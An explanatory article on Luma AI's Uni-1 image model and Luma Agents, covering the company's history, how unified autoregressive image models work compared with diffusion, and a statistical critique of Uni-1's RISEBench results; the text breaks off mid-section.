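# Luma's Uni-1 image model and Luma Agents

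## What did Luma release in March 2026?

Luma AI is a company in Palo Alto, California, that makes software for generating images and video. On 5 March 2026 it announced two products, Uni-1 and Luma Agents. Uni-1 is an image model that creates a picture from a user's description or edits an uploaded picture as the user instructs. Luma Agents is a workspace for whole creative projects. A user describes a project, such as a campaign for a new shoe, and the software plans the work, generates pictures, video, voices and music, and revises the results.

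According to Luma AI's product page, *UNI-1*, the model accepts a text prompt that can be short, long or badly organised. Users can also supply an image to edit, with a doodle on it to direct the edit, or a collage that fixes where each element goes. They can include up to nine reference images to specify a person, object, style or composition. The model produces a single picture with a width-to-height ratio between 3:1 and 1:3.

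Luma Agents puts work on a board, an endless canvas that a team can share. Luma AI's *Creative agents for creative professionals* describes two modes. Brainstorm Mode produces ideas and plans but no media. Create Mode picks a model for each job and generates images, clips, voiceovers and captions, along with versions in other languages. According to Barona's *Welcome To Luma Agents*, a guide on Luma's site, people give direction in ordinary language, gather references, ask for changes and judge quality, while the agents choose models, generate material, evaluate it and revise it.

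### From 3D scans to video

Luma was founded in 2021, and its early business was scanning real places. *Luma AI Releases iOS App*, a notice from the American Society of Cinematographers, describes a phone app that guided users through taking photographs, then built a 3D scene from them in the cloud. The app used neural radiance fields (NeRF), a method in which a neural network learns the shape and look of a scene from pictures. Film crews could use the scenes as backgrounds on LED walls.

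The staff came from that research. In *Investing in Luma AI*, Midha and Radovanovic (2024) name Matthew Tancik, who helped create NeRF, and co-founder Alex Yu, who had published on rendering 3D scenes in real time. They also name a second co-founder, chief executive Amit Jain, who had worked on Apple's Vision Pro headset. They write as investors; their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was leading Luma's second major funding round. Their piece marked the general release of Genie, a Luma model that turned a typed phrase into a 3D object.

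Radiance Fields' *Luma AI*, a profile on a site about 3D capture, treats June 2024 as the point where the company turned to video, with the launch of Dream Machine, a service that makes short clips from text or a still image. Dream Machine had more than 25 million registered users by that December, according to Amazon's *Luma AI announces new video model Ray 2 will soon be available* (2024). Luma AI (2025) put the figure at over 30 million when it launched its Ray3 video model on 18 September 2025.

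Luma had already made part of the case for Uni-1 with Ray3, which it marketed as a "reasoning" video model that worked through a request in text and visual sketches, then checked and refined its own output. Luma AI's *UNI-1*, the technical page for the new image model, explains that the company then changed course again because training on ever more visual material can improve a model only to a point if it generates without understanding. Luma's ambition extends well beyond advertising, and Luma AI's *Luma is your creative partner* gives the company's mission as building general intelligence that can also "operate in the physical world".

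Luma had raised a total of $80 million by December 2024, then raised $900 million in a single round in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI developer Luma AI raises $900M in funding* (2025) lists the Saudi AI company Humain as lead investor, joined by Andreessen Horowitz, Amplify Partners, Matrix Partners and the venture arm of the chipmaker AMD. Bloomberg Government's *Saudi’s Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025) adds that Luma would be the anchor customer of a large Humain data centre. Amazon's cloud division and Nvidia also back Luma.

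Some of these investors also do business with Luma, so not every company on its customer list is independent of it. Humain funds Luma, sells it computing power and is listed among its users. Amazon's cloud division is an investor, Luma's preferred computing supplier and a reseller of its models. Customers with no such stake include Adobe, which built Ray3 into its Firefly design software, and the Japanese agency Dentsu Digital.

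Luma AI's launch press release, *Luma Launches Luma Agents Powered by Unified Intelligence for Creative Work*, names two advertising groups, Publicis Groupe and Serviceplan Group. The trade magazine Campaign Middle East's *Luma launches Luma Agents powered by unified intelligence for creative work* names Publicis Groupe Middle East, a regional arm, rather than the whole group.

### Two months of releases

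Luma Agents became available with the announcement on 5 March, but Uni-1 did not. Three days later, The Decoder's *Luma AI's Uni-1 could be the first real challenger* (2026) reported that the model would arrive "soon", both in Luma Agents and through an API (an interface through which other software calls a model), and that Luma had announced no price. Users therefore apparently couldn't use Uni-1 through the agents at launch. The launch release is consistent with this, since Uni-1 is not among its eight examples of what the agents coordinate, which include Luma's own Ray3.14, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2.

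Luma released Uni-1 to the public on Sunday 22 March. VentureBeat wrote that the release came "on Sunday", in an article with screenshots from Monday 23 March. The Decoder updated its story that Monday to say that anyone could now try the model for free on Luma's site.

The API followed on 5 May, with an upgraded model, Uni-1.1, and a more expensive version, Uni-1.1 Max. It accepts requests to generate or modify an image and returns a PNG or JPEG file. Coverage from the time dates both Uni-1's announcement and its public opening to March. Luma AI's launch post for the API, *Introducing the Uni-1.1 API* (2026), mistakenly describes Uni-1 as "launched last month", which would mean April.

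Until the API opened in May, most people who tried Uni-1 after its March release did so in Luma's app. The Decoder was impressed by its own test picture but warned that the request had gone through a Luma image-generation agent, so the bare model might behave a little differently. Early reviews may therefore reflect the agent's work as well as the model's.

### Some terms

Uni-1 processes text and images as tokens, which are units that each represent a piece of text or a piece of an image. Software converts a sentence or photograph into a sequence of tokens before the model processes it. Luma bills each input or output image as 2,000 tokens, though the model may use a different number internally.

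A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. For each token it works out which other tokens in the sequence matter and draws on them accordingly. Luma describes Uni-1 as a "decoder-only autoregressive transformer". "Decoder-only" means, in practice, that each token can draw only on the ones before it. "Autoregressive" means that the network produces its output one token at a time, each conditioned on everything earlier. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of one-step predictions:

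P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The order matters because if a model writes a plan in words before it draws, every image token can depend on that plan.

Unlike Uni-1, most image generators of the past few years have used diffusion. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it from the whole image over many steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. VentureBeat lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen 3 as diffusion models. Uni-1 was a change of method for Luma, whose video work had used diffusion and whose chief scientist, Jiaming Song, had led research on DDIM, a well-known technique for making diffusion faster.

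A pipeline links separate models so that one's output becomes the next one's input. In OpenAI's DALL-E 3, for example, the language model GPT-4 rewrites and expands the user's prompt, then passes the new text to a different model that makes the picture. A unified model is a single network trained to both interpret and generate images.

An agent is software that uses a model to decide on steps towards a goal and then carries them out, usually by calling other programs and checking what they return. Unlike an image model, which responds to a single request, an agent may send dozens of requests to several models before it delivers a result.

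### The pianist and the pets

Two of Luma's demonstrations give a fair idea of what Uni-1 is for. One follows a pianist as he ages. Luma's published prompt describes a storyboard set at an upright piano in a quiet room. The player begins as a young boy and becomes a teenager, a young man, a parent playing for a child, a middle-aged man and finally an old man. The people and background may change, but the camera angle must stay the same. Luma then asks for only the opening frame, with the boy's mother beside him and sunlight across the room.

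Uni-1 returned a picture and a paragraph describing it. The boy wears a light blue shirt and sits at a white piano while a woman in a patterned skirt watches him. Paint seems to be peeling from the wall behind them. The description says the room is "dimly lit", with soft light from the left, which is not quite the sunlight that the prompt requested. The prompt didn't specify much of the other detail, such as the white piano and a small dark-framed picture on the wall. Such details are difficult to keep consistent, because a generator that drew each of the six frames afresh from the storyboard would probably draw a different piano each time.

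The Decoder shows all six finished frames and reports that Uni-1 made them from a single reference image, with the angle and the scene consistent throughout. VentureBeat also mentions one reference photo. However, Luma's prompt for the opening frame is all text. The most likely explanation is that Uni-1 drew the boy from the text prompt and then used that picture as the reference for the other five frames. This explanation would also fit Luma's product page, which lists "multi-output and multi-turn capabilities" among upgrades still to come, although The Decoder had reported Luma's claim that the model could already refine a subject over several turns of conversation.

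The pet demonstration uses separate snapshots of a curly-haired dog with a pink bandana, a Boston Terrier in a plaid harness and a black-and-white cat. The prompt was to put all three in one scene, wearing academic dress in front of a whiteboard full of scientific diagrams, with Luma's logo in the top left corner. Uni-1 has to use the bandana and harness to identify the right dogs, then change what the animals are wearing while keeping their faces and markings. VentureBeat judged that each animal kept its distinct identity.

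Luma chose both examples. They establish that Uni-1 can do these things, and leave open how often it fails at them.

### Two claims to test

Luma's larger argument is that one model works better than a chain of specialised models, which it says breaks up the reasoning and loses context at each step. In the pet example, suppose a language model looked at the snapshots and passed a written description to a separate image model. The description would include "Boston Terrier" but might leave out the exact pattern of white on this dog's face, in which case the image model would have to invent one. A model that handles text and image tokens in a single sequence doesn't need this handover.

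The argument is plausible, but a good score for Uni-1 would not prove it. The Decoder describes two of Uni-1's main rivals, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as autoregressive transformers too. If Uni-1 beats them, the cause could be better training data, a larger model, or more attention to the kinds of pictures Luma's customers want. A controlled experiment would compare a unified model with a pipeline of similar size, trained on similar data.

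Luma also claims that its agents can carry out creative work "end-to-end", from the first brief to final delivery. In the same press release, Luma criticises pipelines that join separate models together, but it also advertises agents that send each task to whichever model suits it best, and most of the models it names belong to other companies. Luma's answer is that the agents keep a shared context across the whole project, so less gets lost between models. This claim is about the software around the models, so it could be true even if Uni-1 had no advantage as an image generator.

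By Luma's own account, "end-to-end" also has limits. The company lists required human review before public release among its safeguards for large customers, and it warns users that the agent can misunderstand instructions or make wrong assumptions. People are therefore still involved at least at the beginning and the end. Evidence from actual projects is needed to judge how much they still have to do in between and whether the finished work is good enough for a client to run.

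## How can one model both read and draw images?

In its brief description of the design, Luma says Uni-1 is a decoder-only autoregressive transformer. Text and images share what the company calls "a single interleaved sequence", which serves as both input and output. Interleaved means that text and image tokens can alternate in any order, so a paragraph may come between two pictures.

One network can do both jobs because it only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. If a sequence starts with a photograph and continues with a question about it, the most likely next tokens are words, and the network is reading an image. It draws when the sequence starts with a description and reaches a marker that opens a picture, because the most likely next tokens are then pieces of a picture. The formula for the whole sequence is a product of these one-step predictions, whether the tokens belong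 to words or pictures.

### One edit from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall and asks for the same scene in winter. Luma hasn't published how Uni-1 converts pictures to tokens and back, so this section describes how other, documented models do it.

1. An encoder, which is a separate and smaller network, converts the photograph into image tokens. Call them s, for source.
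2. The software splits the user's instruction into text tokens, c, and adds them to the sequence.
3. The transformer writes its reasoning as text tokens, r. It might note that snow would settle on the saddle and along the top of the wall, that the light should be greyer, and that the bicycle stays red.
4. The transformer produces the tokens of the new picture, y, typically row by row from the top left corner.
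5. A decoder, the encoder's counterpart, turns those tokens into pixels.

For the two steps that the transformer generates itself, the formula becomes the following, where ∏ means a product over all the tokens of that step:

p(r, y | s, c) = ∏ p(rⱼ | s, c, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁) × ∏ p(yₖ | s, c, r, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The second product is conditioned on s as well as r, so the model can use both the original photograph and the written plan to draw the new picture. When it gets to the front wheel, it can copy from the tokens of the old front wheel, which are still in the sequence.

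A drawback of generating an image in strict order is that the model can't go back and change a token. If it puts the handlebars slightly too high, it has to make the rest of the bicycle fit. A diffusion model avoids this problem because it adjusts the whole picture at every step.

Luma says Uni-1 reasons "before and during image synthesis". The reasoning before synthesis is step three, but Luma doesn't explain how the reasoning during synthesis works. Uni-1 might insert text between parts of a picture, or make a draft, comment on it and draw again. At least some of the reasoning probably takes the form of written tokens, since Luma lists a separate price for "text and thinking" output.

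### Turning a picture into tokens

A 2048×2048 colour picture consists of about 12.6 million numbers, three for each pixel. Generating them one at a time would be impractical, so designers compress the picture first.

OpenAI's original DALL·E is a useful example because *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes all of its parts. An encoder reduced a 256×256 picture to a 32×32 grid of cells. For each cell, it chose one entry from a codebook, a learned list of 8,192 visual patterns, so the picture became 1,024 whole numbers, called image tokens. A decoder, trained together with the encoder, turned these tokens back into pixels. The researchers then trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 250 million pictures with captions. Each training sequence held up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image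 tokens. Compressing the pictures saved memory. It also helped because a model trained on raw pixels tends to use too much of its capacity on fine texture and too little on the larger shapes that make an object recognisable.

Compression also loses detail. An 8×8 patch of colour pixels takes 1,536 bits to store, while a choice among 8,192 entries takes 13. Ramesh and colleagues show pictures before and after encoding and decoding, and the lost details include the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shopfront and the thin lines of an illustration. The transformer never receives those details, so it can't reproduce them from the source, however well it plans.

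The closest openly documented relative of Uni-1 is probably Emu3.5, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a decoder-only transformer with 34.1 billion parameters that handles text and images in one interleaved sequence. Each image token covers 16×16 pixels and comes from a codebook of 131,072 entries. The text vocabulary adds another 151,854, so the network chooses each token from 282,926 possibilities. An image token carries 17 bits and represents a patch of 6,144 bits, about three times the compression of the first DALL·E. This requires a much better encoder and decoder, which together have 455 million parameters.

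An encoder can also describe each patch with a short list of continuous numbers, without rounding them to the nearest codebook entry. Alibaba's image system does this, using 48 numbers for every patch of 16×16 pixels, as *Wan-Image* (2026) explains. In Alibaba's test on 5,000 pictures, the reconstructions had a smaller pixel error than those of FLUX.1, a well-known image model whose encoder uses patches a quarter of the size. The drawback is that the network can no longer pick the next token from a finite list, something language models do well. It needs another way to generate the numbers, often diffusion.

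A further difficulty arises only when a model uses the same tokens for both reading and drawing. It needs tokens that capture what is in a photograph to answer questions about it, but redrawing the photograph requires tokens that capture how it looks. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (Bie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that tokens from an encoder trained to reproduce pixels carry too little meaning, and that models using them are poor at understanding. Some designers therefore give their model two encoders, one for each job. Luma's March press release mentions a "shared token space", which sounds like a single set of tokens but could also describe a model with two encoders.

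### Speed and fine detail

Patch size determines the length of the sequence. If each token covers 16×16 pixels, a 2048×2048 image is a 128×128 grid, or 16,384 tokens. At 32×32 pixels per token, it is a 64×64 grid, or 4,096 tokens. Luma AI gives a generation time of about 31 seconds per image for Uni-1.1. To finish in that time, a model that produced one token at a time and did nothing else would have to generate about 530 tokens per second with the smaller patches, or about 130 with the larger ones.

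| Pixels per token | Grid | Tokens per picture | Tokens per second for 31 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 256×256 | 65,536 | 2,114 |
| 16×16 | 128×128 | 16,384 | 529 |
| 32×32 | 64×64 | 4,096 | 132 |

The work grows faster than the number of tokens. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so a picture with four times as many tokens involves roughly sixteen times as many pairs of tokens. Reference images lengthen the sequence further. Nine of them at full size and 16×16 pixels per token would add 147,456 tokens, while Emu3.5 can hold only 32,768 in total. Luma may well shrink the references or use coarser tokens, but this is a guess based on the arithmetic.

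Larger patches make generation faster, but each token has to represent more detail. A 32×32 patch of a poster might contain several letters of small print, all of which a single token has to specify. A stronger decoder can help. Emu3.5 has an optional diffusion decoder that takes the same tokens as the ordinary one and produces a picture at twice the resolution, with better lettering and faces. With 16×16 patches, the 4,096 tokens for a 1024×1024 picture would then be enough to produce a 2048×2048 one. However, the decoder adds the extra detail based on what it has learned about how such patches usually look, not on anything the transformer specified.

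Luma bills 2,000 tokens per Uni-1 image, but it calls these "billing tokens" and ties the number to "current settings", so the figure doesn't establish the model's patch size. If each token did represent one patch, the patches would be about 46×46 pixels, coarser than in any of the models above.

Diffusion still has the advantage in speed. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) advertises three seconds for a one-megapixel picture and under fifteen for sixteen megapixels, about four times the area of Uni-1's 2048-pixel output. When Uni-1 came out, VentureBeat described slow generation at high resolution as a known weakness of autoregressive models. It can be reduced, though. The Emu3.5 team first trained its model to predict one token at a time, then briefly trained it to fill in all of a picture's tokens in parallel and revise them over several passes, while still generating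 text in order. The team reports that this makes image generation about 20 times faster with no loss of quality. Luma hasn't disclosed whether Uni-1 uses anything similar.

### "Within the same forward pass"

A model like Uni-1 doesn't think and draw at the same instant, though Luma AI's wording, taken literally, would mean that it does. The company claimed at launch that Uni-1 can reason in language and render in pixels "within the same forward pass", and used similar words for the API in May.

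A forward pass is one run through all the layers of a network. When an autoregressive model generates something, each pass predicts the next token. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. It stores earlier results so that each later pass only has to process the newest token, but this doesn't reduce the number of passes. If the winter bicycle takes 200 reasoning tokens and 4,096 image tokens, the model needs 4,296 passes, and the reasoning that precedes the picture is complete before the model generates the first image token. Parallel decoding like Emu3.5's would greatly reduce the number of passes, but the model would still need more than one.

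During training, by contrast, the whole sequence exists in advance, so one pass can process the photograph, the instruction, the reasoning and the finished picture, and score the prediction at every position. Luma's phrase works as a description of training, but when the model is generating an image for a user, it can only mean that one network handles both kinds of token in one sequence.

The May announcement is more confusing. It says the model settles the structure of a brief "before generating a single pixel", then says that visual thinking and language reasoning "happen together, not in sequence". These claims are hard to reconcile, and only the first fits an autoregressive model.

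### Other ways to join reading and drawing

The simplest pipeline puts a language model in front of a diffusion model. DALL-E 3 does this with GPT-4, and VentureBeat describes Google's Imagen 3 as relying on Gemini similarly. In the notation of the bicycle example, the image model in a text-only pipeline samples from p(y | r), whereas Uni-1 samples from p(y | s, c, r). Luma's complaint about lost context is fair for the text-only design, but much weaker for a pipeline that also gives the image model the source photograph, which a developer can do without merging the two models.

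Wan-Image goes further, with a planner, which is a language model that also reads images, and a visualizer, which is a diffusion model built from transformer layers. Each has its own weights, and Alibaba trained them in separate stages, the planner first. But the two share attention inside every block of layers, so the visualizer can use the planner's internal representation of a request as well as its written description. For edits, the visualizer also receives the encoded source picture. It refines all the tokens in a picture together rather than working from top left to bottom right.

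Alibaba calls this a "natively unified" architecture, but the full system has two more models around it. The first, a prompt enhancer, rewrites the user's request. Its fast version takes about a second and writes 400 to 600 tokens, while a larger version reasons step by step and writes 1,500 to 2,000. For pictures made from text alone, Alibaba uses the enhancer only for certain kinds of request, such as posters, infographics and multi-panel storyboards. After the picture is generated, the second model, a refiner, raises the resolution to as much as 4K and can repair garbled lettering. In Alibaba's own human evaluations, the system beat GPT Image 1.5 overall and trailed Nano Banana Pro. A company's tests of its own product deserve some caution, but these suggest that good pictures don't require a single network.

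LLaDA2.0-Uni, by Bie and colleagues, keeps the single sequence but doesn't generate it in strict order. It uses discrete diffusion, in which the "noise" consists of blanks. The model starts with a block of blank positions, fills in the ones it is most confident about, and repeats this with the remaining blanks until the block is complete. It handles text and images the same way. With B blocks and T rounds per block, it needs B × T forward passes. With illustrative settings of 64 tokens and eight rounds per block, 4,096 image tokens would take 512 passes, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary autoregressive model. Bie and colleagues kept the blocks because earlier work had found that models do worse, especially on text, when every position can influence every other.

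LLaDA2.0-Uni represents images as tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries, which the team trained purely for understanding. These tokens don't contain enough information to rebuild a picture directly, so the team retrained an existing text-to-image diffusion model with 6 billion parameters to work from them instead of a text prompt. This decoder produces the pixels in eight steps and doubles the resolution. The main network has 16 billion parameters, so a good part of this unified model is an image generator of the older type.

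"Unified" is therefore a loose term. VentureBeat wrote that Uni-1 has no separate system for drawing the picture and that everything runs "on one set of weights". That description fits none of the documented systems here, since each has at least a separately trained decoder. Uni-1 very likely has one too, though it isn't known how much of the drawing that decoder does.

### Was Uni-1 a departure from the field?

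VentureBeat also called Uni-1 a "genuine architectural departure from the diffusion-based approach" behind nearly every major image model. Uni-1 does differ in this way from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but mostly not from the Google and OpenAI models whose scores VentureBeat compared with Uni-1's.

The idea is at least five years older than Uni-1. The first DALL·E was a decoder-only transformer that modelled text and image tokens as a single stream, and Luma describes Uni-1 in almost the same words. DALL·E was more limited, since it only turned captions into pictures and wrote no plan, and OpenAI later moved the DALL·E line to diffusion. *Emu3* (2024) presents the Beijing academy's previous model, released that September, as handling text, images and video without any diffusion.

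OpenAI then brought the approach to a mass audience in March 2025, when it made the image generator inside GPT-4o the default in ChatGPT. In a safety document for that release, OpenAI (2025) contrasted this "autoregressive model" with DALL·E, which uses diffusion. GPT-4o's generator had therefore replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default a year before VentureBeat used DALL-E 3 as its example of how the industry worked.

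OpenAI hasn't published a full design either, but *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) contains a hint. One sample picture shows a whiteboard with text that OpenAI's staff supplied in the prompt. The text covers the pros and cons of modelling text, pixels and sound "with one big autoregressive transformer". It lists varying amounts of information per token across media as a drawback, and a powerful decoder as one of the fixes. A diagram in the corner runs from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels. A demonstration picture may not show the model's actual design, but the diagram matches an option the Emu3.5 team built, and it suggests that the choice between autoregression and diffusion is less stark than VentureBeat's account implies.

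The Decoder classes GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro with its rival Uni-1 as autoregressive, but the evidence is stronger for GPT Image 1.5. The label is credible for that model because OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, ChatGPT Images 2.0, treats the GPT-4o generator and version 1.5 as earlier releases in the same line. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes Nano Banana Pro's architecture only as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which establishes that the image model was developed from a language model but not how it makes the pixels.

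Reasoning before drawing wasn't new either. When Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, The Decoder reported that the model checked things like lighting, shadows and camera angle in a reasoning step before rendering. Uni-1 appeared four months later, when Luma's biggest competitors were already selling models of this kind.

Diffusion and related methods are still in use elsewhere in the field. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (July 2026) introduces a flow model, a close relative of diffusion, that learns from images, video and sound together in one architecture. A company can therefore train one network on several media without having it produce tokens one after another.

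### What Luma has not published

The document that Luma calls its technical report on Uni-1 is a short web page with two benchmark charts and a gallery of examples. In late November 2026, Luma listed three technical reports on its home page, none of them about Uni-1.

Luma has not published Uni-1's size, the most basic of the missing figures. Emu3.5's size is public, and *Rho-1* (2026), from the American company Reka, reports that Reka's single-network model has 19 billion parameters. Without a figure for Uni-1, nobody outside Luma can rule out that its scores are simply due to its size.

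Luma has also withheld the tokenizer (the encoder and any codebook) and the decoder. This matters most for the company's central argument, because if a large diffusion model produces the final pixels, Uni-1 has its own handover, from tokens to picture, and some of its visual quality comes from that diffusion model.

Luma has said that it worked with Hollywood cinematographers, visual effects artists and other artists on training data. This gives an idea of who advised on taste, but not of which pictures were used, how many there were or who owned them. The Emu3.5 team, by comparison, reports about 13 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of some 63 million videos. Luma's training method is also unknown. Alibaba started its planner from an existing language model, and the Emu3.5 team used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving scores,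 to improve both its reasoning and its pictures. Luma may have done either or both.

Luma advertises "built-in prompt enhancement, research, and reference gathering" for the Uni-1.1 API. It is unclear whether Uni-1.1 enhances prompts itself as part of its reasoning or a second model does it. If a second model does it, the API includes the kind of prompt-rewriting stage that Luma criticises in other companies' pipelines.

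Luma defines a unified model as one that can hold text, code, images, video, speech and audio in the same sequence, but Uni-1 so far produces only text and images. According to VentureBeat, chief executive Amit Jain told TechCrunch that later releases would add audio and video output. *AGI is multimodal and reality is the dataset of AGI* (2025), an essay Luma published four months before the launch, argues that AI has to train jointly on text, video, audio and images. Luma's technical page on Uni-1 gives no breakdown of the training material, so it is unclear how far the company followed this approach.

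## Does reasoning before drawing produce better images?

Luma AI uses "reasoning" to mean that Uni-1 splits an instruction into parts, resolves the constraints among them and plans the composition, then renders the picture to match. The company's technical page describes this under the heading "Thinking Improves Visual Generation".

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a test of 801 prompts that are hard for even the best image models, includes a request for 23 dice that add up to 131, which anyone can check. A model that draws at once will probably produce a convincing pile of dice with the wrong total, because 23 fair dice add up to about 80 on average and 131 is more than six standard deviations above that. A model that writes first can work out that 23 sixes make 138, which is seven too many, and change seven of the sixes to fives, leaving sixteen sixes and seven fives (96 + 35 =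 131).

In Luma's terms, splitting up the instruction gives two requirements, the number of dice and their total, and resolving them gives the mix of faces. Planning the composition might mean arranging the dice in four rows of five and one row of three, seen from above so that every top face shows. A model that has written "sixteen sixes" can still draw fifteen, but drawing a known set of faces is much easier than finding the right set while drawing.

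### How RISEBench marks an edit

Luma's evidence is Uni-1's score on RISEBench, a test of picture edits in which the model has to work out the result for itself. *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes 360 cases in four categories. These examples from the paper give an idea of each:

- **Temporal (85 cases):** show a piece of fruit after it has rotted.
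- **Causal (90 cases):** show an egg after it has broken.
- **Spatial (100 cases):** assemble a clock from its frame and three loose hands so that it reads 9:45.
- **Logical (85 cases):** solve a maze, a sudoku or a game of tic-tac-toe.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that can read images, scores each result from 1 to 5 on three measures: whether it matches the expected answer, whether everything the instruction did not ask to change has stayed the same, and whether it looks realistic and free of defects. The expected answer is a short text, or a reference image when a shape would be hard to describe. For logic puzzles, GPT-4.1 skips the realism score and marks the other two pass or fail.

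A case counts as solved only if the edited image gets full marks on every measure that applies. In the egg case, an image of scattered shell with the yolk still inside gets a 3, so the edit fails however good it looks. When the paper came out in April 2025, GPT-4o's image generator had the best score, solving 28.9% of all cases and 10.6% of the logical ones.

Under such a strict rule, the results depend heavily on whether the judge gives a 4 or a 5. Six human experts scored 100 of the same pictures, and their scores differed from GPT-4.1's by 0.4 to 0.7 points on average, depending on the measure. Where GPT-4.1 gave a 5, the experts averaged 4.7 or 4.8, so a human judge would probably have failed some of the edits that GPT-4.1 passed.

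### Luma's lead over its rivals

In Luma's chart, whose figures VentureBeat lists, Uni-1 scores 0.51 overall, meaning it solved 51% of the cases. That compares with 0.50 for Nano Banana 2, 0.49 for Nano Banana Pro and 0.46 for GPT Image 1.5. On spatial cases, Uni-1 scores 0.58 and Nano Banana 2 scores 0.47. On logical cases, Uni-1 scores 0.32, compared with 0.15 for "GPT Image" and 0.17 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.

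A different set of 360 cases would have produced slightly different scores. If two models have success rates p₁ and p₂ on n cases, the gap between them needs to exceed the following margin before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95% level):

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

| Uni-1 compared with | Cases | Uni-1's lead in points | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2, overall | 360 | 1 | 7.3 |
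| Nano Banana Pro, overall | 360 | 2 | 7.3 |
| GPT Image 1.5, overall | 360 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Nano Banana 2, spatial | 100 | 11 | 13.8 |
| "GPT Image", logical | 85 | 17 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2, logical | 85 | 15 | 12.7 |

Only the two logical leads exceed the margin. The formula makes the margins a little too wide, because it treats the two models' results as independent when both models faced the same cases and probably did poorly on many of the same ones. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the spatial margin would fall to 9.7 points, and Uni-1's spatial lead would exceed it. The overall margin would fall to about 5.2 points, still just above the lead over GPT Image 1.5. Establishing a one-point lead, like the one over Nano Banana 2, would take about 19,000 cases with the formula above. The overall scores are better described as a tie, though Luma calls Uni-1's results state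 of the art.

Uni-1's lead in the logical category depends on which model "GPT Image" is. The Decoder's description of the chart lists GPT Image and GPT Image 1.5 separately, so the 0.15 most likely belongs to the older GPT Image 1. Other published scores don't settle which model it is. *SenseNova-U1* (2026), which presents another unified model, reports logical scores of 10.6% for GPT Image 1 and 21.2% for GPT Image 1.5. Those scores correspond to 9 and 18 of 85 cases solved, while Luma's 0.15 for GPT Image corresponds to about 13.

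The same source reports 37.6% for Nano Banana Pro on logical cases and 62% for GPT Image 1.5 on spatial ones, both above Uni-1's scores in Luma's chart. These gaps are also within the margin, but they suggest that Uni-1's large logical lead was over weaker models, not its best rivals. *SenseNova-U1* also gives GPT Image 1.5 50% overall, four points more than Luma does. Two results for the same model on the same test can therefore differ by more than Uni-1's lead over either Nano Banana model.

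### A larger test in October 2026

RISEBench's makers have since released a bigger version, RISEBench++, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026). It has 1,000 cases, each in English and Chinese. Temporal, causal, spatial and logical reasoning have 200 cases each. Another 100 ask for things like scenes that break a familiar law of nature, and the last 100 are chains of three to five edits in which each step builds on the one before. The team tested 58 models and systems, including Uni-1. These are some of the results, as percentages of cases solved:

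| Model | Overall, English | Overall, Chinese | Spatial, English | Logical, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 56.6 | 55.5 | 64.0 | 27.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54.6 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 36.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT Image 2 | 47.8 | 46.9 | 60.5 | 15.0 |
| Uni-1 | 45.2 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 40.6 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 8.0 |

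Uni-1 came sixth among the 19 closed models in English and fourth in Chinese, a strong result for a small company. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so both Nano Banana models are clearly ahead of Uni-1 in English, although it narrowly beat them in Luma's chart. In Chinese, the gaps between Uni-1 and those models are within the margin of error. Uni-1 keeps its lead over GPT Image 1.5 in both languages.

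Nano Banana Pro solved twice as many logical cases as Uni-1 in English, which is the most surprising result because Luma's chart seemed to show logic as Uni-1's greatest strength. Uni-1 scored 18%, down from 32% in Luma's chart, but this doesn't mean that it got worse. Most of the cases are new, and GPT Image 1.5 also scored far lower than it had on the old set. Nano Banana Pro, however, stayed close to its 37.6% in *SenseNova-U1*.

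Uni-1's best results were on everyday knowledge of how things change over time. It solved 74.1% of those cases in English, second only to Nano Banana 2. It solved 21.1% of the puzzles with stated rules and 13% of those where it had to infer the rule from the picture.

The judges this time were two of Google's Gemini models, which might be biased towards pictures from Google's own image models. OpenAI's model still finished first, which counts against a large bias. So does a test in which Yang and colleagues compared several possible judges with four human annotators on 200 edited pictures. On whether an edit followed the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash's marks had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ones, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1, the original judge. Agreement on how realistic a picture looked was much weaker for every judge.

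Yang and colleagues labeled the model only as "Luma Uni-1" and used each company's official API. Luma's API launched with Uni-1.1, so they probably tested that upgrade, which would make the result more disappointing for Luma.

### Reasoning switched on and off

A model's rank is weak evidence of whether reasoning helped it, because the models also differ in size and training. Running the same model with and without written reasoning would be a better test, but Luma hasn't published that comparison for Uni-1. Its chart compares Uni-1 with other companies' models, so it can't establish the heading's claim that thinking improves generation.

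Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on an open model in *UniReason 1.0*. They further trained BAGEL, a unified model that writes text token by token but makes images with a method related to diffusion. They then measured its performance when it drew directly, when it wrote out its reasoning first, and when it also revised its first image.

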